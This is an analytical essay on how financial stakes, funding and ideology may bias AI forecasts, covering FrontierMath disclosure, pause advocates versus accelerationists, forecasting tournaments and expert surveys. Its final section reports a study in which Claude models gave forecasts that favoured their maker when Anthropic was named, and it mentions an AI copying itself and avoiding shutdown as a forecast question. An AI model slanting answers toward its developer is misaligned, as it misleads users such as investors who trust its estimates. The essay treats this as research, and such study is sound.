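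The details came out in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch director who later co-founded the automation start-up Mechanize, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

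None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the version OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. By publishing the lower score, Epoch showed it was willing to embarrass a client. The late disclosure was damaging because forecasters who updated on FrontierMath in December could not allow for a stake that Epoch's contract barred it from mentioning. Anyone reading METR's November finding, by contrast, could look up its tokens and office arrangements beforehand.

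### How these stakes differ from shares

An evaluator has a much smaller stake than a founder, but can have more to lose from a single report than an ordinary shareholder. In the earlier example, a safety researcher with $2 million in shares lost $20,000 by reporting an alarming result. An evaluator who earns $200,000 a year, loses their job over the same result, and needs six months to find another loses $100,000. Most unwelcome reports don't get anyone fired, though. If the chance of being fired is 5%, the expected loss is $5,000, and an evaluator with a standing job offer from a developer might lose nothing.

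Shareholders can get rid of their stake by selling once their lock-up ends. A researcher can resign, but their reputation would still depend on their old forecasts, and their ten years of expertise would be worth less if those forecasts were wrong. Organisations also have ties that are hard to end. METR could pay for its own tokens and move out of its shared offices within months, but it can't investigate an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

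Shareholders all get the same market price per share, whatever they have said about the company, but a grant goes only to people the funder chooses. A forecaster who holds equity therefore has a reason to persuade the public, while one who relies on grants has a reason to satisfy a few people who may read the work closely. Relying on grants can favour honesty if the funder keeps supporting researchers who contradict it. Having several funders also helps, because a researcher who loses one still has the others. It helps much less if the funders share the same fears and would all object to the same conclusion.

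## Ideological commitments: accelerationists and pause advocates

Some people would hold their views about AI even if nobody paid them to. Accelerationists want AI development to go as fast as possible, while pause advocates want governments to stop the most advanced work until it is safe to continue. Both camps make forecasts, and each suspects the other of believing what suits its cause.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen said AI risk experts were "paid to be doomers" and set out the accelerationist position that governments should let companies of every size build AI as fast as they can and should leave freely shared models alone. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, later in 2023, he wrote that any slowdown would cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. His investments make it hard to separate his convictions from his financial interests.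 Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, is a better example of conviction with no obvious financial motive. He supports faster development so that people benefit earlier, and he has said that getting explosive growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives.

On the other side, the leader of PauseAI's US branch hopes to win an indefinite pause through protests and lobbying. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

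The forecasts that help the two camps are not exact opposites.

| Question | Answer that helps accelerationists | Answer that helps pause advocates |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | Very unlikely | Likely, unless development stops |
| How large are the benefits? | Huge, and soon enough for people alive now | Modest, or still available after a pause |
| When will AGI arrive? | Soon, for investors; later, for worried legislators | Soon |
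| Could governments enforce a pause? | No, because rivals would carry on | Yes |

Someone's camp is therefore a better guide to the probability of catastrophe they are likely to give than to their date for AGI. PauseAI's US leader thinks people should talk less about dates, because the case for a pause holds whether AGI is two years away or ten. Accelerationists disagree widely about dates. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later founded a company together. Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15.

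### Is a conviction an interest?

Pause advocates have a stake in what governments do, but writers on medical ethics disagree about whether such a stake can create a conflict of interest. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* quotes a definition by Paul Komesaroff and colleagues, who describe an interest as "a commitment, goal, duty, or obligation related to a specific social role or practice". Under that definition, the head of a campaign group has an interest because of that role, while someone who privately agrees with the group may have only an opinion.

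*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) is the best-known argument for not counting convictions as conflicts of interest. Lisa Bero was also the senior author of the Cochrane review of industry-sponsored trials. The article opens with a Scottish judge who rejected a claim against Imperial Tobacco in 2005. He thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had given their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy think this reasoning distracts from financial interests, for which the evidence of bias is much stronger.

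Their argument starts from the rule of thumb that a person can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict of interest. On this view, a researcher can sell shares but can't unlearn a discipline, and if the only remedy is for the researcher to step aside, the interest is part of who they are. This premise seems too strong. A judge whose daughter is on trial can't stop being her parent and has to step aside, yet that is about as clear a conflict as there is. Whether someone can give up an interest also has no bearing on how much it distorts their judgment. The premise is more useful as practical advice, since a rule can require a forecaster to resign from the board of a campaign group, but it would be pointless to require them to stop believing that AI is dangerous.

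Bero and Grundy add that a conflict of interest biases judgment in a consistent direction. Company money favours the company's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate. But a particular conviction, unlike ambition, has a predictable effect. If a pause campaigner's beliefs distort an estimate of the risk, they almost certainly raise it, and an accelerationist's lower it. The direction is harder to predict for the founder of a frontier developer, since warnings about AI can raise or lower the company's value. Taken literally, Bero and Grundy's premise would count the campaigner's beliefs as a conflict of interest and leave it unclear whether Dario Amodei's shares are one, which is surely not what they intended.

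Bero and Grundy also argue that money has a wider reach than belief. They say a sponsor can shape a whole field, as Coca-Cola did when its funding turned obesity research towards exercise and away from diet, while a belief affects only the believer's own work. But a wealthy believer can shape a field too. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have paid for a large part of AI safety research, apparently because they fear AI and not because they expect a profit. Bero and Grundy could reply that this is sponsorship, so rules about money already cover the people who receive the grants. That seems right, but it means a funder's beliefs can give a researcher a funding stake.

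Their last premise is that excluding people for their opinions does harm. They cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration had removed from advisory committees for "intellectual conflicts of interest". In every case the committee's decision then favoured industry, and the agency had never removed anyone for supporting a product. The removals may not have decided the outcomes, but a rule that has excluded only critics is hard to defend. A government panel on AI could easily repeat the mistake, because enthusiasm for an industry's product tends to look like expertise. It might exclude someone who had signed a letter calling for a pause and seat someone who calls AI the greatest opportunity in history.

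Bero and Grundy propose safeguards for beliefs as well as for financial interests. On a panel that awards grants, they would have members write statements about their backgrounds and how these might affect their decisions, and the organisers would then choose people with contrasting opinions. Their rules for financial conflicts are stricter. The chair would have none, fewer than half of the members would have any, and those members would leave the discussion when their interests came up. The article makes a good case for treating beliefs differently from financial interests, but not for ignoring beliefs.

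### The case from medical guidelines

Some organisations that write medical guidelines count convictions as interests. *Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes the rules at NICE, which writes guidelines for England. Under these rules, a "personal non-pecuniary interest" can be a clear opinion reached through research on the treatment under review, a public statement that might reasonably look prejudicial, or an office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. Applied to AI, the rules would cover Jack Clark's essay on automated research, Ryan Greenblatt's published estimates and anyone who runs a branch of PauseAI. The American College of Chest Physicians went further in its 2012 guidelines on blood clots. It gave intellectual and financial conflicts equal emphasis, and put a specialist in research methods with no important conflicts in charge of each chapter.

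A doctor who spent ten years testing a drug and then sits on the panel that decides whether to recommend it is judging their own work. They may find it harder to admit that the drug doesn't work than to give up a speaking fee. *Beyond Money* extends the argument to doctors who refuse to provide a treatment on moral grounds. Their patients go without the treatment whether the doctor's motive is moral or financial. The paper also points out that the US National Institutes of Health's conflict rules cover only money.

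There is less evidence for this side. *Understanding "interests"* says that researchers have studied financial conflicts more, although it cites growing evidence that other interests cause problems too. It also cites its authors' own review of health journals, which found that many writers worry about conflicts involving beliefs, careers, relationships and status. But that review shows what the writers think and doesn't measure how much a belief affects anyone's judgment. According to *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin would split conflicts into incentives, such as money, and conflicting loyalties, which include allegiance to a viewpoint. Loyalty seems a better word than belief for the concern in forecasting. A forecaster's job is to reach an opinion, so the opinion can't itself be the conflict. But attachments to that opinion, such as friends who share it,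 years spent defending it, or an office that depends on it, might distort the next forecast.

### Which came first

Suppose a forecaster concludes that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and joins a campaign for a pause. Critics then dismiss the estimate because it comes from a campaigner. But joining was a reasonable response to the estimate, and doing nothing would have been harder to understand. Similarly, someone who expects AI to make everyone richer might found an AI company for that reason. If acting on a forecast discredits it, only forecasters who don't act on their beliefs remain credible.

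Discounting people who act on their views can also bias the average. Suppose 100 equally good forecasters estimate the risk, and half say 2% while half say 30%. The average is 16%. Twenty of those who said 30% become campaigners. If a government ignores the campaigners, the average of the remaining 80 forecasts falls to 12.5%, even though there is no new evidence about AI. Now suppose 20 of those who said 2% have founded AI companies. If the government ignores the founders but still listens to the campaigners, the average rises to 19.5%. Ignoring both groups brings it back to 16%, but only because this example removes the same number of forecasters from each side.

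Once someone has acted on a belief, that commitment in turn makes the belief harder to revise. A campaigner who lowers their risk estimate from 30% to 3% may lose friends, a role and the sense of having spent five years well. A founder who raises theirs from 2% to 20% has to explain it to the staff. Outsiders who see only the current forecast can't tell how much of it comes from the original belief and how much from the commitment. An estimate from before the person joined the campaign or founded the company helps, for the same reason that Joe Carlsmith's earlier work helps readers judge what he writes at Anthropic.

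Inferring someone's forecast from the policy they want is also a mistake. Two people can agree that the risk is 5% and disagree about whether to stop, because one cares more about future generations and the other about sick relatives. Sevilla has said that he won't endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term. That is a value judgment, so evidence about AI couldn't show it to be miscalibrated.

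### Telling a reasoned view from a fixed one

A strong opinion may reflect strong evidence, so strength is a poor test of whether a commitment is distorting someone's judgment. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, studied rigidity of belief among 6,181 Americans, defining it as updating less in response to evidence. That definition suggests asking AI forecasters what would change their minds, whether anything ever has, and whether they judge convenient and inconvenient evidence by the same standard.

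Andreessen complained that people who fear AI have no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong, but his own position has the same weakness. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error because AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything, and it is hard to see which experiment would count against that. Pause advocates do state conditions for lifting a pause, but the conditions are loose. "Until it is safe" needs a test that a developer could pass, and a campaigner who dislikes AI for other reasons could always say that the scientific consensus isn't broad enough yet.

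Both camps include people who have changed their minds. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to bring about superintelligence sooner, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous. Sevilla started Epoch partly to learn more about AI risk and says he became more sceptical of it as he learned. Both changes suggest some willingness to revise a view despite having a stake in it. Yudkowsky gave up the purpose of his own organisation, and Sevilla moved away from the opinions of many of the people who fund and read his work. But Yudkowsky's reversal is more than 20 years old, so it is a poor guide to how he would treat new evidence today.

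In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested whether people hold evidence to a double standard. They recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it, and gave them two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, even though the researchers had varied which research design went with which conclusion.

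In debates about AI, long theoretical arguments are the evidence to watch for double standards. Someone who rejects the case for catastrophe because it depends on many untested steps, but accepts that full automation will bring explosive growth, is probably applying two standards, since nobody has observed such growth either. Pause advocates who trust such arguments about AI should be willing to trust them about other subjects. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* made this point about people who fear AI, and said that using theoretical arguments only for AI might be "special pleading".

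### Two months of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters argued about extinction and barely influenced each other. Critics thought the two groups had not engaged properly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried again with 22 people and much more time. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the study team expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some members of this concerned group.

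The participants were forecasting the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, argued in an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
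|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, nearly all of it because six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The sceptics can't take much credit for this, since three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three revisions show that the estimates weren't fixed, but they are hard to interpret because they responded to the news a pause campaigner would most like to hear.

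Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately in a final survey. Short-term predictions explained little of it either. Participants suggested about 250 events that might change their minds by 2030, and the researchers asked for forecasts on the best ones. The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

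Both groups still did well at naming evidence that would count against their views. If METR found those abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to just under 23%. The sceptic's tenfold increase is the larger change in proportional terms.

The sceptics' small movement during the study isn't good evidence of stubbornness, because a coherent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later. If an event has probability *π*, and would move the forecaster to *p*₁ if it happened and to *p*₀ if it didn't, then

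*p* = *πp*₁ + (1 − *π*)*p*₀.

With *p* at 0.1% and *p*₁ at 1%, *π* can't be more than 10%, so someone who starts at 0.1% should expect to stay below 1% at least nine times out of ten, however open-minded they are. Someone at 25% has much more room to move in both directions.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one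 very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the gap to general assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. The participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because trusted peers would have a good reason to change their views, but it could also reflect pressure to agree.

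A reader commenting on the institute's summary argued that people in AI safety have more at stake than superforecasters, because they might be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The difference is real but probably smaller than the reader suggested, since a superforecaster's reputation rests on resisting dramatic predictions. The study didn't measure either side's stakes, so it can't show whether they affected anyone's forecast. Such limited movement also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run studies with their academic rivals whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

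Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, had earlier collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he called those who explained everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs forecast worse, especially when they made long-range predictions in their own field. Whether an expert was left-wing or right-wing, or an optimist or a pessimist, mattered much less. If this carries over to AI, which is uncertain, the forecasters to worry about are those who answer every question with a single idea, such as "technology always pays off", "smarter species win" or "the world changes slowly", whether they are accelerationists or pause advocates.

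### The staff who left Epoch

In April 2025 three Epoch researchers, Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems. It aims to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, whose stated purpose was to support AI strategy and improve forecasts of transformative AI. Some of Epoch's money had come from people who fund AI safety. One well-known figure in the effective altruism movement, which overlaps heavily with AI safety, publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor".

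Critics accused Barnett of taking safety money to study AI progress and then using the results to speed it up. Barnett replied that he had never received money earmarked for slowing AI, that Mechanize had separate funding, and that it didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his old job. One critic answered that "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett also denied that taking a salary from a charity obliges anyone to share its donors' opinions for life. He seems right about that, and Epoch's stated purpose did not include slowing AI down. Mechanize's founders had also been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, so it seems unlikely that they invented their scepticism to justify a business.

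Nobody in this dispute showed that the founders' plans had changed an Epoch forecast. Erdil's late date for transformative AI would probably not have excited investors, although it might reassure someone who worried about moving too fast.

The critics had a better argument about trust. Developers and safety researchers may tell a forecasting organisation less if they think its staff will use what they learn to start a competing company or to speed up work they consider dangerous. Funders may also hesitate to support people who disagree with them. Some critics thought Epoch should have hired people who shared its funders' values.

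Screening forecasters for their views would build a selection effect into the forecasts. An organisation that hired only people who expect AGI soon would have turned Erdil away. A funder can reasonably decline to pay for work it thinks harmful, but it shouldn't then treat agreement among the people it funded as independent confirmation.

Screening for conduct, by asking hires of every opinion to promise not to found an AI company afterwards, still selects for opinion, though it looks fairer. An applicant who thinks such companies are immoral gives up nothing by promising, while one who sees a 10% chance of founding one worth $5 million to them gives up an expected $500,000. The optimists would go elsewhere, and in many places the contract might be unenforceable. An informal norm strong enough to stop people would probably select for opinion too.

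An Epoch employee argued against such a restriction, saying people will naturally use what they learn for whatever they think is best. Another participant asked whether staff who left OpenAI over safety should use their experience only in ways OpenAI would approve of. Hardly any of Mechanize's critics would want that. But although people can't leave their general expertise behind, they can be required not to use a developer's confidential figures.

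A forecasting organisation should therefore screen only for conduct that affects its forecasts or breaks a confidence. It could forbid staff to take unpublished data with them when they leave, and require anyone negotiating with investors to say so and stop working on forecasts that those investors might read. An employee in that position already has a financial stake, even if the resignation is months away. The rules would have to apply equally to a researcher leaving for PauseAI with a developer's private test results.

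## What AI forecasts show about the effect of stakes

The best measurements of how a stake changes judgment come from courts, drug trials and stockbroking. Researchers have also collected thousands of AI forecasts, and could in principle compare the answers of people with a lot to gain from AI with those of people with little to gain. But the main surveys group forecasters by field, country or skill, which are poor substitutes for data on what they own and who pays them.

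### Insiders and outsiders

AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that insiders probably predict human-level AI too early. It reasons that a forecast depends partly on knowledge and partly on temperament. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. So the people who know most about AGI were often optimistic before they knew much, and they tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

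AI Impacts tested the argument using public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in other areas of AI. The data include only 13 predictions since 2000 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. They also date from a time when AGI was a small specialty, before it became the declared goal of several large companies.

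AI Impacts thought the smaller group would account for most of the error. Suppose 1,000 well-informed people would give an average date of 2060, and the 100 most optimistic, who average 2042, go into AGI research. The other 900 then average 2062. Compared with the average for all 1,000, the AGI researchers are 18 years too early and everyone else is only two years too late. The public also hears more from insiders. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions since 2000, so AI Impacts concluded that a simple average of public predictions was probably decades too early.

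Expert forecasts have since moved earlier, the opposite direction from that correction. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The expected wait shrank by 27 years in the eight years between the surveys. A reader in 2016 who added two decades to allow for optimism would have settled on 2081, 39 years later than the researchers' current date.

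That doesn't refute the selection argument, because the 2042 forecast also comes from people who chose to work on AI, and they may be more over-optimistic than they were in 2016. The shift also wasn't uniform. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys and finds that researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey. Still, a gap between two small groups isn't enough evidence to justify correcting a forecast by decades because of who made it.

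The 2023 survey comes closest to comparing people with different financial stakes, because Grace and colleagues split its 2,778 respondents into industry and academia. Both groups gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. People in industry gave a slightly higher median chance of an extremely good outcome from high-level machine intelligence, at 12.75% compared with 10% among academics.

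These small differences are weak evidence about frontier developers. The comparison would put an engineer with $2 million of Anthropic shares in the same "industry" group as one who writes software for a supermarket. People in industry were also less likely to answer, and their share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. This underrepresentation has probably got worse. Portfolio reports that the latest survey invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that frontier developers' researchers are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less there than they used to.

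Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both large supporters of AI safety work, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a sceptic might suspect that mostly worried people answered. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the subject vaguely in the invitations and paying respondents $50 in 2023. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so most were probably not activists, although people can have strong opinions about subjects they've hardly thought about.

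### What a gap between groups can mean

Suppose staff at a frontier developer expect AGI in 2032 on average and outside researchers expect it in 2042. The staff may have seen unreleased models that justify the earlier date. They may have taken the job because they already expected AGI soon. They may also own shares that rise when other people expect it.

Each explanation produces the same ten-year gap but calls for a different response. If the staff have better information, outsiders should move their forecasts towards 2032. If the gap comes from selection, informed opinion lies between the two dates, probably closer to the larger group's. If the shares cause the gap, readers should discount the earlier date. All three explanations may be true at once, and a survey that records only jobs and dates can't show how many of the ten years each explains.

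Equal answers don't show that stakes have no effect either. Suppose the median estimate of extinction risk in academia is 5%. Working in industry might give people information that raises their estimate from 5% to 8%, while their financial interests bring it back down to 5%. The two groups would then report the same median even though the stake had a substantial effect.

Large gaps also appear where a difference in stakes is an unlikely explanation. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a date, and gave the other half a date and asked for a probability. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied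 a 50% chance within 34 years. If rewording the question can add 17 years, a gap of that size between two professions is weak evidence that either has an ulterior motive.

Readers can compare what Joe Carlsmith writes at Anthropic with his earlier estimates, but a better test would compare many employees' forecasts from before and after they joined a developer. Researchers could ask job applicants for a private forecast before any offer, then ask those hired again a year later, when some of their shares had vested. This would control for the optimism they brought with them but not for what they learned at work, so the test would also need people who gained the same access to information without receiving shares. Outside evaluators working inside a developer are the closest available comparison group.

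If *E* is the employees' average date and *C* is the average for this comparison group, the effect of equity is roughly

(*E* after − *E* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

Suppose the employees and the evaluators both start with a forecast of 2040, and after a year the employees say 2033 and the evaluators say 2035. Inside information and colleagues' opinions could explain the five years by which both groups moved, and the employees' shares could explain the other two. This estimate would still be rough, because Anthropic has let in only six METR employees, who have ties of their own, and because Anthropic's staff may make more friends there than visitors do.

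Random assignment would provide a cleaner test. A developer could hire 200 safety researchers and randomly give half of them shares and the other half cash of the same value. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the form of pay. This would test the effect of equity in the same way that the experiment with forensic experts tested the effect of allegiance, but a developer has little reason to run an experiment that might show its safety staff to be biased.

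### Did people with less at stake forecast better?

If stakes distort forecasts, people with smaller stakes should be more accurate, other things being equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament looks well suited to testing this because it included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most superforecasters don't work in AI, so they should have less to gain from exciting forecasts about it, although they have a reputation for caution to protect.

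*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters and experts disagreed about when an AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other challenges. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI specialists gave 9%, but only five of them answered.

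Hadshar compares these forecasts with other people's, not with outcomes, so they show who was more cautious but not who was right. The superforecasters' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. In the tournament they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, but in a survey afterwards they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions differed, and Bostrom might be easy to convince, but the gap is still a reason not to treat any one of these figures as the group's settled opinion.

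The tournament's payment rules also make the superforecasters' agreement less reassuring. For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have persuaded one another with good arguments or learned what the others were likely to answer.

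Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025, the outcomes of which are now known. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Many probably belonged to or sympathised with the AI safety community, so if the theory that funding rewards alarm is right, they should have overestimated progress.

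| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
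| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the five benchmarks, overestimated progress on one and underestimated it on two. On Cybench they expected a gain of 27 percentage points, but the gain was 47. Their biggest miss was revenue, which was almost twice their forecast. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast to only about $19 billion.

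These errors don't fit the charge of alarmism well. The forecasters underestimated AI's hacking ability and commercial success, though higher forecasts of either would have made their cause look more urgent. They overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem, an outcome a campaigner might well hope for, but Epoch AI suspects that many of them picked a small round number.

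The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. They said 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty for those medians is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the large error on weapons again came from expecting too little danger.

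Some of the errors came from assumptions about developers' stakes. Many respondents thought that developers would be reluctant to report high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this lowered their forecasts, and that a similar suspicion about OpenAI may have contributed a little to the error on weapons. The companies had motives both to withhold strong results and to advertise them, and the forecasters gave too much weight to the first. A fourth question, about AI's powers of persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI, itself an interested party, removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

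Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Beliefs about the distant future may not matter much for one-year benchmark forecasts, since someone can expect test scores to rise sharply and still think the tests are a poor measure of real work. A proper test of stakes would sort the 421 people by employer and shareholdings, with enough people in each group to detect a difference.

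Having less at stake in AI doesn't seem to have protected people from error about biological risk. Epoch AI cites another study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous work in biology. Together, these results show no advantage for people with less at stake in AI. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a bad one-year forecast soon lowers a forecaster's place in a public ranking. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third out of 421, therefore had a strong incentive to be accurate.

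### Can an AI model be an interested party?

Language models now help write forecasts. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their RAND study on AGI forecasting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The study recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Nothing suggests that the models slanted the study, but anyone who relies on a model for this kind of work would want to know whether it tends to favour its maker.

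Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested this with two forecasting questions. In the first, AI Bubble, a user says they are thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. A lower probability makes the investment look safer. The researchers changed only the company's name, using Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

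In the second, AGI Tweet, the user shares a post in which Gary Marcus argues that large language models won't lead to AGI. The user asks how likely any company is to reach AGI with such models, in most versions by 2035. The post ends by tagging one of the six companies. The tag shouldn't affect the answer, because the question covers every company.

Betley and colleagues wrote each question in three styles and collected 1,000 answers per style for each company, plus 3,000 answers with no company named. That makes 21,000 answers from each model to each question. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when the prompt named the model's own maker instead of another company.

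| Model | AI Bubble: chance that the bubble pops | AGI Tweet: chance of AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | Much smaller rise than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | Similar to Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No consistent change | No change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, the GPT models were neutral and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into Anthropic and would lose half of it if the bubble pops. Lowering the probability of a pop by 6.5 points would understate the expected loss by $325. That probably wouldn't change many decisions, but the investor couldn't notice it from a single answer.

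The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are more reliable than those for Opus 4.6. The two newer models favoured Anthropic in all three styles of the AI Bubble question, while Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect in the plainest style. In AGI Tweet, nearly all of Opus 4.6's small effect came from the plainest style, and Gemini's result also came mainly from one style.

### What changing one word can show

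A human employee differs from an outsider in temperament, knowledge and pay. In these experiments, the same model answers the same question, and only the company's name changes. Any difference between the two sets of answers therefore can't come from inside information or from the kind of person who chooses to work at an AI company.

Nobody could do this with a person, because an Anthropic engineer can't work for Google for the length of one question, and would remember the first version when asked the second. Researchers can instead assign different people to different sides, as in the experiment with forensic experts, but they need many people to average out individual differences. A model starts each conversation without memory of earlier ones, so Betley and colleagues could ask thousands of times and detect an effect of two or three percentage points.

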